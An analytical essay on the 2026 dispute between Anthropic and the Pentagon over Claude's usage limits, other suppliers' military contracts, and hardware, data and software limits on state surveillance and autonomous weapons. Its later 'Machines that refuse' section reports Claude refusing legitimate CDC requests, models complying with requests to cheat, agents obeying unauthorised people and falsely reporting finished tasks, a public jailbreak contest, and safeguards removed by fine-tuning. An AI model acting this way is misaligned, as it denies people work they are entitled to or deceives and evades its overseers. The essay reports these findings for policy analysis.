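### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the relationship as smooth at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received agreements of the same size that summer.

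Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing the military to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all Pentagon contracts for AI services.

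Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two exclusions in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Michael came to believe that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. By his account, the company's leaders told him on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the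 company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

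Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

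Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two laws that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
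| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Strikes down that designation and the wider bans | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. When it turned out that the company couldn't do this, the government dropped the claim, and its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin found no evidence for this, and noted that the government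 was meanwhile discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the risk from future versions in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once kept it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, a commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon will need new versions, and each will reflect Anthropic's choices. Katsas held that the 2018 law's definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," so the law covers such choices even when the motive is honorable.

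He also rejected the free speech claim. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deception, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own discussions pointed to other threats. Henderson's reading fits the statute better, because nearly any supplier that designs its own product could "manipulate" it in the majority's sense. But the majority's concern was a real one, since an army that can't predict when its software will refuse an instruction has reason to look for an alternative.

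On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant the request, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive. The court had apparently not decided by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law still stands.

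Neither court held that the Pentagon has to accept a supplier's limits. Even if Anthropic won completely, the ruling would protect a company from punishment for refusing a sale but would not commit the government to anything.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's designation. It said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third against letting AI make high-stakes decisions about people, as in a "social credit" system. OpenAI published parts of the contract the next day, but the full text is not public.

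The published text let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes". It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Its surveillance terms mostly listed existing laws that the Pentagon would follow. Critics pointed out that these laws permit much of what Anthropic had refused to allow, including searches of purchased data.

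OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the hurried announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On March 2 he announced an amendment that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", explicitly including tracking them with personal data the government has bought. Altman also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using the service.

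The clause on purchased data is a real concession, because agencies maintain that the law lets them search such data without a warrant. But the amendment covers only "intentional" surveillance, so an analyst looking for foreign agents could describe the Americans in her results as incidental. It also opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as permitting any surveillance that is already legal. And it doesn't protect most foreign students and tourists in the United States, because they are not "U.S. persons".

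The weapons clause is weaker because it depends on the Pentagon's own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so later changes can't loosen the limits. This may soon matter because Trump has ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. But even the 2023 version may not require a human decision on each target.

OpenAI relies partly on technical arrangements. The models run only in the cloud, not on computers inside weapons. OpenAI controls the filters around them, and some of its engineers have security clearances and work with the system. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, as with any other customer, but that it doesn't expect this to happen. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which the press obtained. Altman opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the Pentagon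 to offer every AI company the terms that OpenAI had accepted.

### What other companies accepted

Most of what the public knows about other suppliers' terms comes from press reports.

| Supplier | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms the Pentagon rejected | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI, as amended | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Barred where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
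| Google, as reported | Not intended for mass surveillance without human oversight | Not intended for autonomous weapons without human oversight |
| xAI, as reported | Any lawful use | Any lawful use |

According to press reports from April 2026, Google's agreement gives the company no right to veto lawful operations and requires it to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. The phrase "not intended for" describes a purpose, so a use the company never intended would probably not count as a breach.

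Hegseth's "any lawful use" memo did not produce identical contracts. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's written limit on purchased data a few days after it had expelled Anthropic for insisting on its own limits. The Pentagon may have treated the companies differently because OpenAI's wording tied its limits to existing law, or because of Anthropic's public criticism, as Lin concluded. Either way, a limit the Pentagon agreed to is better evidence of its intentions than one a company tried to impose on it.

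### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

The clearest case of a supplier enforcing its terms against a military comes from Israel. On August 6, 2025, *The Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language outlet *Local Call* reported that the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Sources told the reporters that the unit aimed to collect "a million calls an hour". Some said intelligence from the recordings had helped the army choose bombing targets in Gaza.

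Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers prevented it from reading the stored material, so it relied on its own business records. These supported parts of the press reports about the unit, including its use of storage in the Netherlands.

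Microsoft acted within two months, without a court or a regulator, but journalists had found the breach through leaked documents and insiders. An earlier Microsoft review, published that May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using its products to harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged then that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.

Microsoft's withdrawal may not have stopped the surveillance. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, so the main consequence of breaking its rule was that the unit had to move.

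### Whether companies should set the terms

The Pentagon holds that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Hegseth wrote that this was not a matter for "unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that the military can't plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

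Officials worry that a single businessman could decide whether an army can carry out an operation, as happened in Ukraine in 2022. Elon Musk refused to extend his company's Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet because he feared that the attack would escalate the war.

Amodei agrees that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. He says Anthropic never objected to a particular operation and excluded only two uses, one because the law had not caught up and the other because the technology wasn't ready. On this view, private terms fill a gap that Congress has left. A promise of "any lawful use" does not fill that gap, because the executive decides in secret what it considers lawful.

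The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, has argued that Congress, rather than the Pentagon or a company, should set the rules for military AI. So someone can believe that the government treated Anthropic illegally without wanting Anthropic to write surveillance policy.

The objection to private control is strongest when a company can intervene during an operation, as Musk did. It is weaker against limits that a company states before the sale, such as Anthropic's two exclusions, because the government can then buy from someone else. The real-time phone call that Michael described would have been closer to a veto, though it would have applied only to uses the contract already ruled out.

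Private terms are also weak because a company can drop them without approval from a legislature or anyone else. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. In February 2025, Google abandoned a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Both companies had new customers to gain from these changes.

### Whether the threat to leave is enough

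A supplier can see very little of how its model is used on a classified network. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not read the military's prompts to Claude or shut the model down. Software on the network gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores either. The usage limits were therefore "purely contractual", and Anthropic would have had to learn of a breach from the Pentagon, a contractor or the press.

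Michael cited the executive's inquiry about the operation abroad as evidence that Anthropic was a threat, so other suppliers may now hesitate to ask similar questions. OpenAI's cleared engineers could notice more, but they may see only part of the work, and secrecy rules would limit what they could tell their own managers, let alone the public.

If a supplier does find a breach and leaves, the damage depends on how quickly the government can replace it. Let D be what the government loses each month without a comparable model, m the months it needs to install one, and p the chance that the supplier discovers the breach. Let g be the monthly gain from the forbidden use. If the next supplier permits that use, the breach pays for itself after

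p × D × m / g

months. In an invented example, D is 5, m is 6 and g is 3. If the supplier is certain to discover the breach, the government comes out ahead after ten months. If the chance is one in ten, it comes out ahead after one. The government can also shorten m by installing a second supplier's model before it breaks the first one's terms.

The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that m was about six months in early 2026. Claude was hard to replace in the short run, and the military used it in the war with Iran even after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it. But several other companies were willing to sell comparable models. The Pentagon could also run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Their developers cannot withdraw a copy that the government already has, and many attach few or no conditions.

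One company's withdrawal from a military AI project may change little. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven. Google let the contract lapse the following year, and other firms took over the work.

Losing a supplier would hurt a government more if every leading company insisted on the same limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that many engineers would welcome shared limits. But their employers have reasons to accept looser ones, since each can win the contract that another gives up. An explicit agreement among competitors not to sell could also lead to an antitrust case.

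The government's power to punish may matter most. Anthropic stood to lose a $200 million agreement by refusing the Pentagon's terms, but it estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. More than 100 of its business customers contacted it with doubts about working with the company. Henderson warned that any replacement supplier would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a threat.

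Anthropic still refused, and it survived. The refusal won public support, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. But Lin's injunction blocked the broadest penalties within a month, and Anthropic was large enough to fight in two courts at once. A small contractor that earned most of its income from the Pentagon probably could not have waited for the courts.

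Congress could make refusal safer by amending the 2018 law so that openly enforcing a contract term never counts as manipulation. It could also require the Pentagon to publish the limits it accepts, and let suppliers report suspected breaches to the congressional intelligence and armed services committees. Suppliers could then respond to a suspected breach without ending their service, and the committees, which have the power to investigate, would learn of it.

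### A search and a weapon

Contract terms are poorly suited to policing surveillance. A model that summarizes travel records for a counterintelligence case does much the same work when it profiles protesters, so even a supplier that can count an agency's requests may not recognize the forbidden ones. The agency could search a whole dataset before the supplier found out, and keep the results after the contract ended. The agency also doesn't need the best model, because an older or open-weight one can sort through location data well enough.

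Cloud hosting can help suppliers detect large-scale breaches of their terms. Unit 8200 needed so much storage that its usage appeared in Microsoft's accounts, and a supplier that hosts both the data and the model could notice a similar pattern. A clause against using purchased data is also easier to check than one against "mass surveillance", because it concerns where the records came from.

A supplier has more influence over autonomous targeting before the weapon exists. Engineers must adapt a model to a drone's sensors and small computers, test it and correct its mistakes, and a company that refuses to do this work can delay the project. OpenAI's cloud-only rule has a similar effect, since a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a distant server. But the rule does not stop a cloud model from choosing targets in advance and sending the list to the drone.

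Once a weapon carries its own copy of the software, the supplier loses nearly all its influence. The copy works without the supplier's servers, and few companies would refuse to repair a system that soldiers depend on during a war. The military can also avoid the large AI laboratories by hiring defense firms that specialize in autonomous weapons.

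## Limiting what the state is able to do

A government that has the data, the weapons and its own engineers can usually manage without a supplier that refuses to help. People who distrust such a government can try to prevent it from having some of these. For example, if no agency keeps records of people's past movements, analysts cannot search them, even if government lawyers approve the search.

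### Leaving power unbuilt

*Incapacitating the State* (Levinson, 2014) begins with the dilemma that a state strong enough to protect and educate its people is also strong enough to oppress them. The usual answer is to control the state through courts, elections and diplomacy. Levinson argues that where those controls are inadequate and the possible harm is very large, people can instead reduce the state's power or never build it, an approach he calls incapacitation.

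Levinson's main example is Germany at the end of the Second World War. Henry Morgenthau, the US treasury secretary, wanted to demolish its factories, flood its mines and divide it into two countries of farmers. This would have left Germany too poor to make war, but also too poor for much else. President Roosevelt at first agreed to the plan. The State Department wanted to rebuild Germany instead, and the Marshall Plan eventually did so in the west, with good results. In the introduction to *Law for Leviathan*, Levinson calls limiting a state's power "much cruder" than making rules about how to use it, because it sacrifices the benefits of that power along with the risks.

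Steven Cash, a former CIA lawyer, applies similar reasoning to American surveillance in *Capabilities Not Authorities*, an essay for The Steady State, a group of former national security officials. He argues that legal limits worked while leaders felt bound by them, and that the real limit now is what agencies are able to do. That is too strong, since agencies still lose in court and sometimes obey. But the records officials collect also pass to later rulers whom nobody had in mind at the time. In 1943, members of the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's population registry because the German occupiers were using it to find Jews.

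The test in the first section assumed that the government already had the forbidden capability. Suppose instead that it has to spend C and wait T months to build one, which would be worth g a month in an emergency lasting E months. Breaking the promise then gains it

g × (E − T) − C,

or nothing useful if the emergency ends first. Building also gives people time to notice. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that someone exposes the work, the chance of exposure before it is finished is 1 − 0.95ᵀ. That is 5 percent for a project that takes a month and 84 percent for one that takes three years.

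### What Nixon gave up

The United States spent 25 years developing biological weapons, and President Nixon ended the program just after it succeeded, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. On November 25, 1969, he renounced the weapons and limited research to defense. In February 1970, he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Over the next three years, the military destroyed its stockpile, which included more than 200 pounds of anthrax.

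Nixon did not think he was giving up much by ending the U.S. biological weapons program. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes growing public criticism during the Vietnam War and advice that the weapons were risky and had little military use. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons became hard to reverse because it also covered the means of making them. He decided that the government would no longer operate any plant that could produce large quantities of biological agents or toxins, according to GAO's February 1972 report, *Problems Associated With Converting Defense Research Facilities To Meet Different Needs*. The Food and Drug Administration took over the biological complex at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, and planned to have all the scientists there study the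 safety of food and drugs. Fort Detrick in Maryland, the main research center, would have cost about $190 million to replace. It had employed 1,800 people, but most of the specialists had left, and the fewer than 600 people who remained were mostly support staff.

After the United States renounced biological weapons, Fort Detrick became a center for cancer research. In *Remarks Announcing the Conversion of Fort Detrick, Maryland*, Nixon recalled that nobody could enter the area without a top secret clearance, and he invited scientists from all over the world, including the Soviet Union. A later president could have revoked the renunciation quickly. But to get the weapons back, he would have had to find laboratories and a production plant, recruit and clear a scientific staff, and test what they made. That would probably have taken years, and the agencies using the old buildings would have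 objected early on.

The dismantling was incomplete. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976) describes how the CIA kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, in a little-used storeroom for five years after Nixon ordered its destruction. No more than three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the agency's work at Fort Detrick, and those who knew of the toxin thought someone had destroyed it, although the CIA could find no records confirming this. The stock was discovered only because the agency's director repeatedly asked staff to report questionable activities and an officer from outside the project reported it.

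The renunciation also failed to convince the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most. It allowed any offensive research that defense required, some of it secret. Wampler writes that this, along with other evidence, led the Soviets to suspect that the United States had never stopped its weapons program. Outsiders could see that Fort Detrick had changed, but they couldn't confirm that no other laboratory had taken over its work. A secret copy of a database would be far easier to hide than a laboratory.

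### Surveillance without the means

Alston and Carugati, in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, describe a ratchet in which new technology lets officials see more of people's lives, and courts or legislatures respond late, with rules that apply only from then on. Agencies keep the information they have already gathered. Limits on capability can interrupt this process at several points, but they differ greatly in how long they would delay a government that changed its mind. The times below are rough estimates.

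| Limit | What rebuilding would take | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Not collecting or buying data | A contract and a few weeks, while brokers still sell it | The broker, contracting staff and auditors |
| Deleting data after 90 days | Nearly five years to regain a five-year archive | Storage engineers, and outsiders only if they audit |
| Keeping databases apart | Days or weeks | Staff at the agency that hands over its data |
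| Encryption with keys held elsewhere | Years for a whole population, if possible at all | The company, then its customers |

A government can limit what its successors are able to do by not collecting data. In the mid-1960s, officials proposed a National Data Center to combine the statistical records of federal agencies. Members of Congress attacked it as a threat to privacy, and the government never built it. Declining to buy data from brokers today is a weaker limit, because the brokers keep it and an agency can get several years of history with its first order. If the law also stopped brokers from keeping the data, much of that history would not exist for a later government to buy.

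**Deletion** limits how far back a search can go. If an agency that deletes location records after 90 days later breaks its promise, it starts with only three months of them. Governments have deleted valuable data before. In 2011, Britain shredded about 500 hard drives from its abandoned identity card scheme. In 2018, the NSA began deleting about three years of call records because phone companies had sent some that it had no authority to receive, and it couldn't separate them from the rest.

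Shredding a drive doesn't prove that nobody copied its data. An agency could make deletion easier to check by encrypting each month's records with a separate key held by an outside body. When that body later destroyed the key, every encrypted copy would become unreadable. The agency could still save an unencrypted copy while it had access, so the outside body would also have to control how data leaves the system.

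Keeping databases separate protects people less than it used to. Austria gives each resident a different number in each area of government, computed so that one office can't work out the number another uses. But experiments by Lermen and colleagues showed that language models can match people without a shared number. A government can also order agencies to share data, as President Trump did in a March 2025 executive order against "information silos". The following month, the US tax agency agreed to give immigration authorities some taxpayers' addresses. Its acting head decided to leave, reportedly because of the agreement. Such departures are among the few signs of data sharing that the public is likely to see.

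Strong encryption leaves the keys on millions of phones, so an agency has to attack them one at a time or make a company weaken its product. In 2016, a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI open a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI paid an outside firm to break into that one phone. In early 2025, Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted backups. The press reported the order within weeks, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from Britain, so customers there learned that they had lost it.

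Encryption does not protect information that people hand over in readable form, such as the location data that apps collect and brokers sell. For that data, a legislature would need both to ban government purchases and to limit what brokers may keep.

### A weapon that needs a person

The best precedent for a physical limit on weapons is the nuclear lock, which keeps a weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with very few Americans guarding them. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. Later versions of the lock sit deep inside the weapon and can disable it after too many wrong codes.

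Code locks on nuclear weapons stop thieves, allies and rogue officers who don't have the code, but they leave the president free to use the weapons. An earlier arrangement did bind governments. From 1959 to 1963, launching the American Thor missiles based in England required two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American.

An autonomous weapon could have a lock in its firing circuit. The circuit would stay open, preventing the weapon from firing, until a separate chip received a coded message from an operator. Each message would identify one target and expire after a few minutes. The targeting software couldn't forge a message because it wouldn't have the operator's key. The requirement for human approval would then depend on hardware as well as software.

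A state could fit its drones with a part that prevents them from firing without a signal from a human operator. On a cheap drone, a technician might bypass that part in an hour, but modifying thousands of drones would take weeks or months and involve depots, suppliers and many soldiers who might disclose the change. A lock built into the fuze would take longer to replace. But a drone with such a lock couldn't fire if the enemy jammed its radio link, and jamming is a main reason armies want autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine have avoided jamming by flying some drones on long fiber-optic cables, which keep a person in contact but limit the drones' range.

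Military users may also bypass a lock that slows them down. Bruce Blair, a former nuclear missile launch officer, said the Air Force had once set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it.

**Records.** The hashes that Gubrud and Altmann proposed can also link records into a chain. If eₙ is the latest entry in a log and H is the function that produces the hash, the software computes

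hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁).

Changing an old entry then changes every later hash, so an outsider who keeps only the latest hash can detect tampering anywhere in the log.

To stop anyone from leaving an attack out of the log, designers could connect the log to the weapon's lock, so that the weapon won't fire until the log returns a receipt. Similarly, Google's Chrome browser has since 2018 rejected new website certificates, which vouch for a site's identity, unless they come with proof that a public log has recorded them. The method suits database searches even better than weapons, because a search can wait for a receipt, whereas a drone may have to fire while its communications are jammed.

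**Software updates** need protection too, since an update could remove the requirement for a receipt or an operator's message. A weapon can be built to install only software that carries two digital signatures, for example one from the procurement office and one from the testing office. Similarly, at least three of seven trusted volunteers from different countries must attend when the managers of the internet's address system use its master key.

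Requiring two Pentagon offices to approve changes to a weapon's software would stop a careless commander but not the defense secretary, who can give orders to both offices. Binding the secretary would require a signer he can't give orders to. Under *Bowsher v. Synar*, an official who answers to Congress probably couldn't hold a veto over the US army's software. An ally could provide the second signature for a weapon that both countries operate, much as Britain held one of the two keys to the American Thor missiles based there. Either arrangement would need a faster route for urgent security repairs, and a government could use that route to disguise a forbidden change as a repair.

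### Machines that refuse

A more ambitious idea is to build AI systems that refuse illegal orders, as Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025). As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes it, AI agents should reject illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The proposal is modeled on the law governing human agents. Employees must obey the law whatever their boss wants, so the boss can't escape it by delegating. A law-following weapon would restore some of the restraint a government loses when it replaces soldiers with machines.

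Soldiers must disobey clearly unlawful orders, but it can be hard to decide which orders those are. In 1956, Israeli border police shot nearly 50 Arab villagers for breaking a curfew that many of them hadn't heard about. The court that convicted the police said that a black flag flies over such an order, warning that it is illegal. An order to a drone to fire on peaceful protesters would be just as clearly unlawful, but an order to search purchased location data would not, because agency lawyers say it is legal.

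If a government AI system follows the executive's reading of the law, it will run any search the executive considers lawful. If it follows the supplier's reading, the supplier has the kind of veto the Pentagon objected to. Courts have ruled on too few of these questions to settle them. A legislature could write a short list of acts that every government model must refuse, such as ranking citizens by their political views, and have an outside body test whether the models refuse them.

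Even a good list of acts for a model to refuse would leave hard cases. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but damaging when AI does them at great speed or scale. For example, an officer may do no harm by reading one public post, but a model that reads everyone's could. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. A model told to refuse "intentional" surveillance, the term in OpenAI's contract, would have to guess what the analyst intended.

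The government can also change the model. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called machines that work properly "embodiments of law", but whoever writes a machine's rules can also rewrite them. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. An agency with its own copy of a model could do the same in private, or switch to a model that never refused orders. Law-following AI would therefore need the same separate custody as weapon software, and an outsider would have to sign every new version.

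Models may break rules that nobody has removed. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) gave people and language models explicit instructions to cheat on someone's behalf. Most of the people refused, while most of the models complied. Warnings to the models worked best when they named the forbidden act and came from the user, so they offer little protection when the user is an official who wants to break the law.

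Deliberate attacks did more damage. Andy Zou and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest to attack 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts made an agent break its rules. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts and control of a computer. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

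Newer models may do better, but even a small failure rate matters when an official can keep trying. If a model refuses a forbidden request 99 percent of the time, an official who tries 100 rewordings has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. Unlike a soldier, who would remember the earlier requests and might report them, a model in a fresh session has no record of them, so the software around it should send every refusal to an overseer.

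Models also refuse things they should do, as Claude did with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In combat, such a refusal could get people killed. Simple checks are more reliable where they are possible. A court could sign its warrants digitally, and a database could open a person's file only after verifying the signature. This check wouldn't require judging whether the search was lawful or whether the analyst really had a warrant.

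### What a country gives up

Limits built into software are hard to make binding because software is easy to copy and change. This is a bigger problem for surveillance than for targeting, because a copied database is complete and ready to use, and another office can adopt the search tools, as happened after Congress closed Total Information Awareness. A copy of a drone's software is useless without drones. But once an army has thousands of them, the problem is nearly as serious for targeting, and the remaining protection is any hardware the army would have to replace to remove the limits.

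It is also hard to remove a forbidden use of a model while keeping the permitted ones. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) managed this for dangerous biology by filtering information about it out of the training text. The models stayed poor at the subject through extensive retraining, and their general abilities hardly suffered. Filtering would not work for surveillance, because a model that can summarize a spy's messages can also summarize a protester's, so the limit has to apply to the data the model is given. Targeting software that finds a tank for an operator can also find it for an autonomous weapon, but designers can put a lock on the separate firing circuit.

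Fear of rivals is a much stronger argument against limits on targeting than against limits on domestic surveillance. Wittes (2014), in *Legal Safeguards, Not Disarmament*, rejected unilateral US disarmament in a cyber arms race and preferred legal limits on the NSA. That argument is fair for spying on foreign governments but weaker for Americans' location records. Deleting those records would not strengthen a foreign army, though it might make some foreign agents harder to find.

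A country that limits what its weapons can do may lose battles to an enemy that does not. Nixon could renounce biological weapons because he had other weapons that served the purpose better, but an army facing swarms of autonomous drones might have no such substitute. The country could exempt defenses against missiles and drones from the limit, as Directive 3000.09 largely does. It could also store tested software for autonomous attack and give the only key to an outsider, who would release it only if a rival used such weapons first. Having that software ready would shorten the time the country needed either to respond or to break its promise.
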